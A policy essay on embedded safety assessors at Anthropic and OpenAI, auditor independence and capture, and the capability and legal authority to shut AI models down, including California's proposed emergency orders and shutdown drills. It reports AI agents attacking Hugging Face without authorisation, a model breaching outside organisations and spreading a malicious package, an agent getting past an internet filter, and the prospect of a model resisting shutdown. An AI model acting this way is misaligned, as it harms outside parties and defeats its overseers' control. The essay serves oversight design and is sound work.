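In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave outside evaluators access on terms the companies had negotiated themselves. Anthropic gives METR the highest of its three tiers of access. By Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. They also need economic and operational independence, enough access, and the freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

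METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies and is funded by donations from individuals, foundations and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic supplies the six METR employees with computers and office space. This compromises METR's independence much less than a fee would, though METR would lose a rare opportunity if Anthropic took the equipment and access away.

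The terms on publication are also strong. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to redact information in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae quotes the company as saying that METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

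Anthropic seems to have moved toward these terms during the negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. Another said that a detail a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be needed to judge how dangerous its model is.

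Anthropic's staff can share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except in a few excluded categories. An engineer worried about an ignored alarm could therefore mention it in casual conversation. But Anthropic chose both METR and the exclusions. No law requires it to keep METR in particular, so METR's favorable terms last only as long as Anthropic wants an evaluator of this kind.

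Anthropic compares its program with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but bank examiners answer to the government and can rely on its legal powers. A bank cannot end the supervision because it dislikes an examiner's conclusions, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access. METR could then tell the public, which would probably embarrass the company badly.

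Anthropic's other evaluators are less independent. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need the company's approval before they publish anything. Those in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's access and publication rights after its current review, which gives SecureBio a reason not to displease the company.

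The consulting firm Accenture has a larger conflict of interest. Its AI business, Faculty, is to test whether Anthropic's models behave as intended. Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have also each committed at least $1 billion to developing safeguards together. If Faculty found that those safeguards failed, it would be criticizing its parent company's work and one of its most valuable partners. This is much like Andersen's position at Enron. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

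### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

The four assessors that OpenAI signed up in November are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing "cool off periods". The terms differ a lot among the four assessors.

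Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of the pilot in some detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine some of the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception and other bad behavior. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

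Transluce can ask to see more, and OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This right is valuable because if an assessor reports that it asked for the security alerts from June and the company said no, customers can draw their own conclusions.

Apollo Research has a team of six and four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, the aim described in its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo will look for this behavior in training, in tests and in OpenAI's everyday internal use, and will check whether a monitor could spot the reasoning behind it. It has done joint research with OpenAI before, including tests of methods to prevent such behavior. That experience should help Apollo find problems faster, but it also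 gives Apollo a relationship with OpenAI to protect.

Goodfire is the least like an auditor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to debug and improve models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The blogger thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favor, but a company that might get another such offer has far more at stake than an audit fee.

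METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also wanted to analyze incidents inside the company, such as the Hugging Face attack. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on an agreement about its scope.

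Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the program's most serious gap for anyone who wants to know whether OpenAI keeps its promises. The assessors may learn a great deal about the models without finding out whether staff respond to alarms as the company says they do.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
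|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each member of Transluce's team |
| Who pays? | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and office space | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing and equipment |
| Who sets the scope? | Anthropic sets the exclusions: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | OpenAI and each assessor agree on a scope; OpenAI decides on Transluce's later requests |
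| Who may publish? | METR, without a veto; it can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, subject to redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Who can end the work? | Anthropic can stop granting access | Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks and Apollo's after four months; more work needs OpenAI's consent |

### What OpenAI can keep out of a report

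Press accounts of OpenAI's control over the reports vary. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI can limit how much evidence Apollo publishes to support its conclusions, but has agreed not to conceal data merely because it is unfavorable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organization has sued OpenAI.

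The terms that Apollo published, which thezvi quotes, are more precise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. If the evidence is redacted, readers may still have to accept a conclusion largely on Apollo's word.

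Transluce has agreed to a stricter limit, which bars it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on research models, so a public report under these terms might have left out the models that caused the most trouble in 2026. The full version would still go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is useful if the committee is willing to overrule the executives, but the public would not know what the committee had read.

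Disputes over access and redactions also stay within OpenAI. Transluce first raises them with its contact at the company, and can then go to the executives and the committee. Anthropic can require redactions in METR's reports, within the categories fixed beforehand. Neither program has an outside judge who reads a redacted passage and decides whether the company had a good reason to hide it. A retired judge with a security clearance could do this in an afternoon for most documents, without the developer having to reveal anything to the public.

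The rules about staff could matter even more. Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorized, though it can suggest names. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so publicly.

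OpenAI can defend this by arguing that one employee may be mistaken and that a rumor in an official report could do damage. Requiring Apollo to check what it hears would be reasonable, but asking the company to confirm a statement also reveals that somebody made it. If only five people were on duty on the night of an incident, managers could easily guess which of them had talked. An assessor could protect its sources better by asking for all the records from that night and looking for the fact there.

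Short deadlines create a different kind of dependence. METR and Redwood's investigators had so much material from the Hugging Face attack that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgment than human researchers. Mother Jones quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Transluce will have six weeks to get through a large number of transcripts. An assessor in that position will probably rely on AI too, or on the company's staff to tell it where to look.

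Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and give Transluce broader access. This is a sensible way to build trust, since neither side has done much of this before. However, Transluce will be writing its first report while it waits for OpenAI to settle the terms of the second assessment. Transluce takes no fee, but it could still soften its criticism a little in the hope of getting better access.

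### Altman's promise of "employee-like access"

In September, Altman promised "employee-like access" after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. The November terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and couldn't read Slack would struggle to do an ordinary job. Such limits probably hinder an investigator even more, because people often discuss a problem in messages long before anyone writes a report about it.

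OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The assessors get source code, training data and unreleased models, far more than most outside testers had two years earlier.

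The lack of standards is a good reason to experiment, and OpenAI may still deliver what Altman promised if the pilots lead to broader access. But Anthropic had no standards to follow either when it published its terms for METR a month earlier, and Altman's phrase had a fairly plain meaning. OpenAI has not kept the promise until it widens access, however good the work it has allowed. If it never widens access, the only penalty will be some loss of trust.

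### The dispute over three dismissed researchers

OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation. The ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, according to thezvi, who takes no position on whether the company was right.

The three researchers see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. They argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. When he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate, given what Altman had promised in public, nobody had a good answer.

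Balesni could see how the company treated its assessors, so his account deserves some weight, though he and the others OpenAI dismissed have an obvious grievance. Their criticism of the agreements could be right even if they broke a confidentiality rule and OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them. People who treat the agreements and the dismissals as a single dispute tend to use their view of one to settle the other.

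OpenAI needs to enforce confidentiality. A developer that could not punish leaks would be unlikely to let outsiders near its models, and thieves have already stolen one of METR's keys. But employees who have watched three colleagues lose their jobs over a collaboration with outsiders may well say as little as possible to the next assessor. Thezvi calls this a potential chilling effect. It could occur even if every dismissal was justified, because engineers who are unsure what they may share will share less than the rules allow.

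OpenAI could reduce the effect by stating in writing what employees may tell an embedded assessor. For example, it could promise not to discipline anyone for giving the assessor truthful information about safety, as long as the assessor has signed a confidentiality agreement and the information stays on the company's own systems. This would add little risk of leaks, since the assessor would be bound to secrecy too. Employees would find the promise more believable if someone other than their managers decided whether a disclosure met the conditions.

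### Licensing auditors and letting the state assign them

In November 2026, an expert panel in California proposed stronger remedies, under which the state would license auditors and could assign them to developers. Licensing mainly addresses competence and conflicts of interest. A state could refuse a license to a firm that helps build the safeguards it assesses, and withdraw the license of one that hides a serious problem. Losing a license would greatly increase *L* in the condition above, which is the auditor's loss if someone exposes its silence.

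But a license does little to change who selects the auditor. The American government has recognized certain credit-rating agencies since 1975, and banks and investors came to rely on their ratings. Before the financial crisis of 2008, those agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. The banks that issued the securities chose and paid the agencies, and could switch to one that gave higher ratings.

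The US Senate voted in 2010 to have a board assign rating agencies to certain securities. Congress then replaced the requirement with a study, and issuers still choose their agencies. This suggests that companies that now choose their own auditors would strongly resist having them assigned, even soon after a disaster. It also gives some reason to think that assignment is the more important of California's two remedies, since companies would probably not fight so hard against a change that didn't affect them.

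Licensing could also make the shortage of auditors worse. A strict state might refuse to license anyone who had worked with a developer in the past two years. That rule would exclude METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce from auditing OpenAI, and might leave only a large consulting firm with little experience of frontier models. A better rule for the first few years would ban fees, shares and joint products, but allow past research with the developer if the auditor disclosed it.

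Letting the state assign auditors gives power to officials who have their own interests. A governor could choose the most hostile auditor for a developer out of anger, or the most lenient one to secure its tax revenue. A random draw among licensed auditors would prevent this if there were enough of them. With only two or three, the state could at least publish its reasons for each choice and stop the company from ending the audit early.

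### Capture, and the harms nobody looks for

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital rights nonprofit, has warned of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of the company it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because evaluators who spend a year in a company's offices will make friends there, depend on its staff for explanations, and start to find its reasons for delay sensible. In a field this small, many of them will also have worked for a developer or will hope to.

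Bank supervision, Anthropic's model for its program, has had this problem. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine how it supervised banks. In his 2009 report, Beim described examiners as too deferential to the banks where they were stationed. One employee told him that capture had set in within three weeks. These examiners worked for a public institution, and no bank could fire them, so having the state assign AI auditors would not protect them from capture either.

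Rotation is the usual remedy. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years. A shorter period might suit the pace of change in AI, but evaluators need months to learn a developer's systems. Replacing all six METR employees at once would waste most of what they had learned. Replacing two of them every six months would give each person eighteen months inside the company while regularly bringing in people who had no friends there yet. Their METR colleagues outside the company could also review each report before publication, using only the written evidence.

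CDT also warns that audits overlook some harms. Auditors find what they look for, and the companies have mostly invited them to look for misaligned models and dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. A parent could read four favorable reports on OpenAI's models and still not know whether ChatGPT was making a lonely teenager lonelier.

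Experts on deceptive models may not be the right people to study that, and adding every possible harm to METR's assignment would make its work shallower. If a state assigned the auditors, it could instead require separate audits of harms that developers have little wish to investigate, and let consumer groups, teachers and doctors propose topics. The choice would no longer depend on which risks most worried the companies and their assessors.

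## Shutdown capability and the authority to use it

An auditor who learns that a model is breaking out of its test environment needs somebody who can stop it. Stopping a model takes both the technical capability and shutdown authority, which is the right to order a halt, whoever holds it. Politicians and journalists often call the means of stopping a model a "kill switch", which misleadingly suggests a single machine that can be unplugged.

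Someone can have the ability to shut down a model without the authority to do so, or the reverse. SpaceXAI, for example, rents computing capacity to Anthropic. The owner of a data center can usually switch off the machines in it, but its right to do so depends on the contract. A state official with a legal right to stop a model would still depend on the company's engineers to find every copy.

### Four kinds of shutdown

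Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The software regularly saves the model's current weights in a file called a checkpoint, so that a crash doesn't destroy the work. An engineer can therefore stop the run and lose only the progress since the last checkpoint, and the company can resume from there at any time. But the checkpoint is a working model, which staff can still copy and use after the run stops.

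AI agents are harder to shut down completely because they use tools and can start programs on other machines. During a misconfigured test, one of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Shutting down the model would not have removed the package from those systems.

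| Kind of shutdown | Who can act | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting a training run | The engineers who operate it, or managers who instruct them | Minutes, once somebody decides | Checkpoints, other runs, and programs that agents have started elsewhere |
| Halting internal use | The company's security staff and executives | Minutes for a version they know about, days if they have to search for others | Versions that nobody has listed, and the public service |
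| Withdrawing a hosted model | The company, with any cloud firms that sell access to it | Hours | The weights, internal use and older models |
| A government order to do any of these | An official or court with the legal power, acting through the company | As long as the government takes to decide, plus the company's own time | Anything outside the order's terms or the government's jurisdiction |

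Developers can often stop public access to a model more easily than internal use. Customers reach a hosted model through a few gateways that the company controls, whereas research teams may each keep their own version. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to find and stop the last version of the research models involved in the Hugging Face attack. A developer that says it has "shut down" a model should say whether it has stopped public access, internal use, or both.

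### A switch commits nobody to using it

OpenAI staff chose to let the June 27 evaluation run, so a better shutdown switch would not have stopped it. If a company alone decides when to use its switch, it can promise in good faith to have one and still never use it.

A good shutdown mechanism makes a promise to stop easier to keep, although the company still decides whether to use it. In the condition *p* × *F* + *R* > *G*, the gain from breaking the promise, *G*, includes the cost of the halt that the company avoids. If executives can contain one model only by shutting down all of them for a week, they will tolerate a lot of risk before doing so. If they can isolate that model for an hour, *G* is much smaller, and even a modest penalty may be enough to make them keep the promise.

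A shutdown switch becomes part of a commitment if the company decides beforehand what will trigger it. For example, a company could promise to stop any run within an hour if an agent reaches the internet without permission, and an auditor with the logs could check whether it did. A promise to stop "if the risk becomes unacceptable" leaves the decision to the company's judgment on the day. Many existing triggers depend instead on what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies, and every policy in METR's original study used these capability thresholds. Such a threshold would not require a halt if an agent escaped using skills that the company already knew about and had accepted.

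A fixed trigger constrains a company only to the extent that the company is obliged to leave it alone, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause without needing anyone's consent. Giving someone else the right to stop the model solves this problem, but that person may be careless, hostile or easy to pressure. One way to limit the damage is to require higher authority for more disruptive shutdowns. An embedded evaluator could have the right to stop one run for 24 hours, so a mistake would set that run back by a day. A committee of the board could extend the stop to a week, and only a regulator or court could withdraw a product from customers.

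A developer could also reverse the default, so that a risky run stops unless an evaluator renews permission every morning. An evaluator with doubts could then stop the run without an executive's agreement. An executive who wanted the run to continue would have to persuade the evaluator, and there would be a record of the conversation.

### SB 1047 and the first attempt at a legal duty

Senate Bill 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required that, before starting to train a covered model, a developer be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to the summary on the legislative database LegiPlex. Covered models were, roughly, those that used an extremely large amount of computing power and cost more than $100 million to train.

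The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and, if the developer controlled them, the operation of the model and all its derivatives, such as a version customized for one customer. Before shutting anything down, the developer would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. It would also have had to describe in detail, in advance, the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown.

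SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to shut down their models and to specify when they would do so, but it would have let each company set those conditions itself. Officials would have had no emergency power of their own to order a shutdown, though the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction against a company that broke the law.

OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face all criticized the bill, and Jackson reports complaints about "technically infeasible requirements" in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but emphasized how difficult it was to make rules while evidence about the risks was still limited. The office of the Governor of California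 (2024) announced the same day that he had asked experts for an "empirical, science-based" analysis of what frontier models could do. Their 2025 report did not mention a kill switch.

Newsom changed his mind after the incidents of 2026. On September 18, he ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations that included a kill switch (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The order went beyond SB 1047 in one useful respect by calling for an independent organization to verify continually that the switch works (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). Jason Goldman, one of four experts who advised the state, said the order addressed "whether a model can be reliably shut down" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

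### California's proposed emergency order

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November and treats capability and authority separately. Developers of large AI systems would have to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state would also gain the power to order a shutdown when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that companies would need verified protocols for containing risks.

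UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, gives the most detail on how an order would work:

- Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk of losing human control.
- The order would take effect at once. The developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it in the meantime.
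- Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed.
- The California Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

The second part of the trigger, a serious risk of losing control, matters because it could cover incidents that fall short of a catastrophic risk. State law defines a catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the attack on Hugging Face probably came nowhere near that. But hundreds of agents had joined an attack that nobody at OpenAI had authorized or noticed, which could reasonably meet the second part.

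Even so, the state could not have used the power in time if it knew only what OpenAI knew. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own models until July 20, and then started shutting them down without an order. The power would have been useful on June 27 if someone inside had disagreed with the decision to continue and could have told the state. The report also proposes that developers report critical incidents within 48 hours, instead of the 15 days the law now allows. If the alarm had counted as a reportable incident, this would have moved the deadline from July 12, when the attack on Hugging Face was already under way, to June 29.

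Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a compliance blog post, objects that terms such as "emergency" require judgment rather than measurement. It makes the same objection to the SAFE AI Act, which three members of Congress outlined on November 19 and which would let the federal government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The objection is fair, but no legislature can list every emergency in advance. A law could keep the general standard and name a few measurable events that normally meet it, such as an agent attacking an outside company or a developer failing to locate every running copy of a dangerous model within a day.

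California cannot currently order such a shutdown, and the legislature would have to create that power. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said that he will work quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic publicly welcomed progress on independent evaluation of models, but the part of its response that Jefferson Public Radio quotes does not mention the shutdown power. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that kill switches might attract enough votes in Congress to override a presidential veto, though he is not confident.

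### The halts of 2026

Between June and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI carried out at least five halts, one of them because of a government order.

| What stopped | Trigger | Who decided | How long | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | A federal export-control order | The Commerce Department restricted foreigners; Anthropic cut off everyone | 19 days | That the models had stopped answering |
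| Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning (August) | The aftermath of the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until August 28 | Very little |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments (August) | Its models' breaches of outside organizations came to light shortly before | Anthropic | Several weeks for the training environments | Very little |
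| OpenAI's work with tool-using versions of its best models (September) | An agent that got past an internet filter, by one account | OpenAI | OpenAI set a condition for resuming, not a date | Very little |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor results in internal tests | OpenAI | Permanent; GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on November 17 | That the model had not gone on sale |

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model. Falcon Internet's *Claude Fable 5 Is Back* (2026) reports that Anthropic received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 to suspend access for all foreign nationals. According to *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, by the Russian technology site The Geek, the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended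 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Moon (2026) reported the suspension in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* seven hours after the order arrived.

A narrow order led to a complete public shutdown because Anthropic lacked the tools for a more limited shutdown. California's "least restrictive measure" standard would have little effect if developers could not cut off one feature, region or group of users separately, so a shutdown drill should also test whether they can.

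The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by The Geek, attributed the order to fears that certain prompts could make Fable 5 help with cyberattacks. A report by Amazon researchers had described such a jailbreak. According to the personal blog baquir.is-a.dev, Anthropic's tests then found that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the government removed one source of dangerous help while comparable ones remained available.

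Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was taken offline, so few customers can have come to depend on it, and they still had Anthropic's older models. Its return also caused problems for users. Subscribers could at first use only half of their weekly allowance on the model, and a new filter blocked some harmless programming requests, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. One benchmark group reported that the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, though nobody has independently verified this.

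OpenAI's decisions in August came closest to following a trigger set in advance. On August 7, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. On August 18, it announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of its largest planned run to August 28. But OpenAI both wrote the definition of "critical" and judged whether Astra met it.

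Reports link OpenAI's September pause to different incidents. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) connects it to an agent that got past a filter and queried an outside chatbot during a training run on September 20. The Associated Press connected it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, and would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Since OpenAI decides which models are its most capable and how confident it needs to be, outsiders would have struggled to judge whether it had resumed too early.

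Anthropic described its halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on August 31. Suspending cyber evaluations meant, among other things, that the company learned less about how dangerous its models were. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and customers had to wait about two to seven weeks for the replacement. How much OpenAI lost from the training pauses depends on whether it used the chips for other work. If it did, it lost some time on one project but not the rent on its hardware.

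That possibility also makes a training pause hard to confirm. Someone monitoring a data center's power supply would see that the chips were busy whether or not training had stopped. An outsider would need records of which jobs ran on the chips, and neither company had embedded evaluators when it announced these halts.

The four voluntary halts are evidence that developers will stop valuable work, but not that they would do so without publicity. Both companies had recently disclosed serious incidents, and continuing as before would have reduced trust in them and perhaps led to legislation. On June 27, when only OpenAI's staff knew about the alarm, the evaluation continued.

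### Who decides when to start again

OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on August 28, though no outsider had approved the restart or tested whether the company's fixes worked. Twenty-three days later, an agent got past the internet filter. This second failure may have been unrelated to the first, and the agent may have been in a different run. A right to stop a model is much less useful if the company can restart it the next morning without outside approval.

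Aviation regulators decide both when to ground an aircraft and when it can return to service. The United States grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, and did not let it carry passengers again until November 2020. Boeing could not approve its own repairs. The case also shows the risk of relying on a single regulator, because China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

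Control over the restart gives the government a lot of leverage. Politico, as relayed by The Geek, reported that the government lifted its controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its detection of risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on the release of new models. These are sensible requests, but an official could also hold out for a political favor while a company loses money. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

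The danger is greater if the experts who assess the threat answer to politicians. Staff at the federal center for AI safety, which is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A governor may have political motives too. California's proposal handles this fairly well because a court can review the order and officials must lift it once the danger has passed. The state could improve the proposal by having someone outside the government lead the follow-up investigation, since an emergency agency may not be the best judge of whether the state overreacted.

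### What a shutdown cannot reach

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model. If Meta released a model and found a serious danger days later, it could take down the download page, but thousands of people might already have copies. SB 1047's shutdown requirement covered only models that the developer controlled, which was realistic but excluded those copies. Nobody can stop a model once its weights are published, so testing has to happen before the developer decides to publish.

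Copies of a closed model may also run outside the company. Fable 5 was available through Amazon's and Google's cloud services as well as through Anthropic (McCann 2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*), so a shutdown had to include those services. Anyone who had stolen a model's weights would ignore a shutdown, and Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. A capable model might also try to prevent its own shutdown, so the switch should not depend on any system the model can alter.

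Customers depend on a model more the longer they use it. Losing Fable 5 after three days was a nuisance for most of them, but after two years a hospital might be using such a model to sort urgent cases, and switching it off could hurt patients. The developer could reduce the harm by automatically sending requests to an older model, provided that model can do the job and the company has enough spare capacity to run it for everyone. A developer that plans for this early will also find it easier to shut a model down, because fewer customers will be pressing it to keep the model running.

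False alarms are the main argument against a sensitive trigger. Halting is worthwhile on average if

*chance that the danger is real* × *harm that the halt prevents* > *cost of the halt*

Suppose a real escape would do $500 million of harm and a halt would fully prevent it. If stopping a training run costs $5 million, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real escape is above 1%. Withdrawing a public model might cost $100 million, which would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 20%. The same alarm can therefore justify stopping a training run but not withdrawing a product. It also makes sense to start with the cheaper halt, since the company may learn during the first few hours whether it needs the expensive one.

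The calculation leaves out how false alarms affect the people who receive them. If nine out of ten alarms are false, staff will probably hesitate to act on the real one, and managers may raise the threshold until the alarms stop. A developer should count how many of its shutdowns turn out to be unnecessary. A count of zero would also be worrying, because it could mean that the developer shuts systems down only when it is already certain of the danger.

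### What a useful drill would measure

Bureau of AI advises companies to record how they can disable each important system, who can do it, how long it takes and what breaks downstream. It suggests starting with a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imaginary emergency, then running a live drill where feasible. It also advises keeping the results, including the failures.

A live drill at a frontier developer could begin with an auditor handing the engineer on duty a mock alarm at three o'clock on a Sunday morning. The auditor would time several stages separately, because different problems cause delays at each:

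- From the alarm to the decision. A delay here suggests that staff don't recognize the danger or don't know who may decide.
- From the decision to the first halt. This shows whether the person on duty has the necessary passwords and permission, or has to wake an executive.
- From the first halt to the last. A long gap probably means that staff had to search for copies nobody had listed.
- From the halt to a safe restart. The auditor would check whether anyone could resume the run without approval.

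A fast shutdown is of little use if some copies of the model keep running. To test whether the company can find every copy, the auditor could arrange in advance for a trusted employee to start ten harmless copies in places that are easy to overlook, such as an old research project or a rented server. If the response team finds eight, it has missed two copies that the company's own list of running models would never have revealed. The auditor should also check whether programs started by agents kept running after the agents stopped.

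A developer can frequently practice halting live training runs because a checkpoint saves most of the work. It cannot reasonably cut off every customer each month, but it could withdraw a model from 1% of its traffic and see whether the older model takes over. It could also practice a narrow halt by disabling one tool or one region without affecting the rest.

One successful shutdown drill would prove little. A company whose shutdown fails a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing ten drills in a row. If staff know the date in advance, even ten successes may only show that they can prepare. Surprise drills at different hours and on different systems are more informative, as are records of what went wrong in each.

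A drill is a much better test of whether staff can shut a system down than of whether they would. Staff will stop almost anything if they know they can resume work the next morning, but in a real emergency they may expect to lose weeks. An auditor could make the choice more realistic by running the drill in the week before a major release and not revealing at first that the alarm is false. The company would strongly dislike this, so it should agree to the terms long before it knows which release the drill will interrupt.

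## Binding rules and what it costs to break them

A developer that agrees to a shutdown drill can also cancel it. A binding rule takes away that freedom or makes it expensive to use. For an outside body to establish and punish a breach, the rule needs four parts:

- a duty definite enough for people to agree on whether the company has kept it
- a way for someone outside the company to detect a breach
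- a sanction large enough to matter
- an enforcer who is able and willing to impose it

A law could require developers to stop a run within an hour of an agent reaching the internet without permission. That duty is clear, but if only the company has the logs, nobody else will know about a breach. If the fine is $10,000, the company can treat it as a cost of continuing the run. If the state's only AI specialist is busy with another case, or the governor is counting on the company's taxes, the state may never collect the fine. Any one of these gaps can leave the law no stronger than a promise. The White House accord, for example, has deadlines but no sanction.

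### Laws in Europe and three American states

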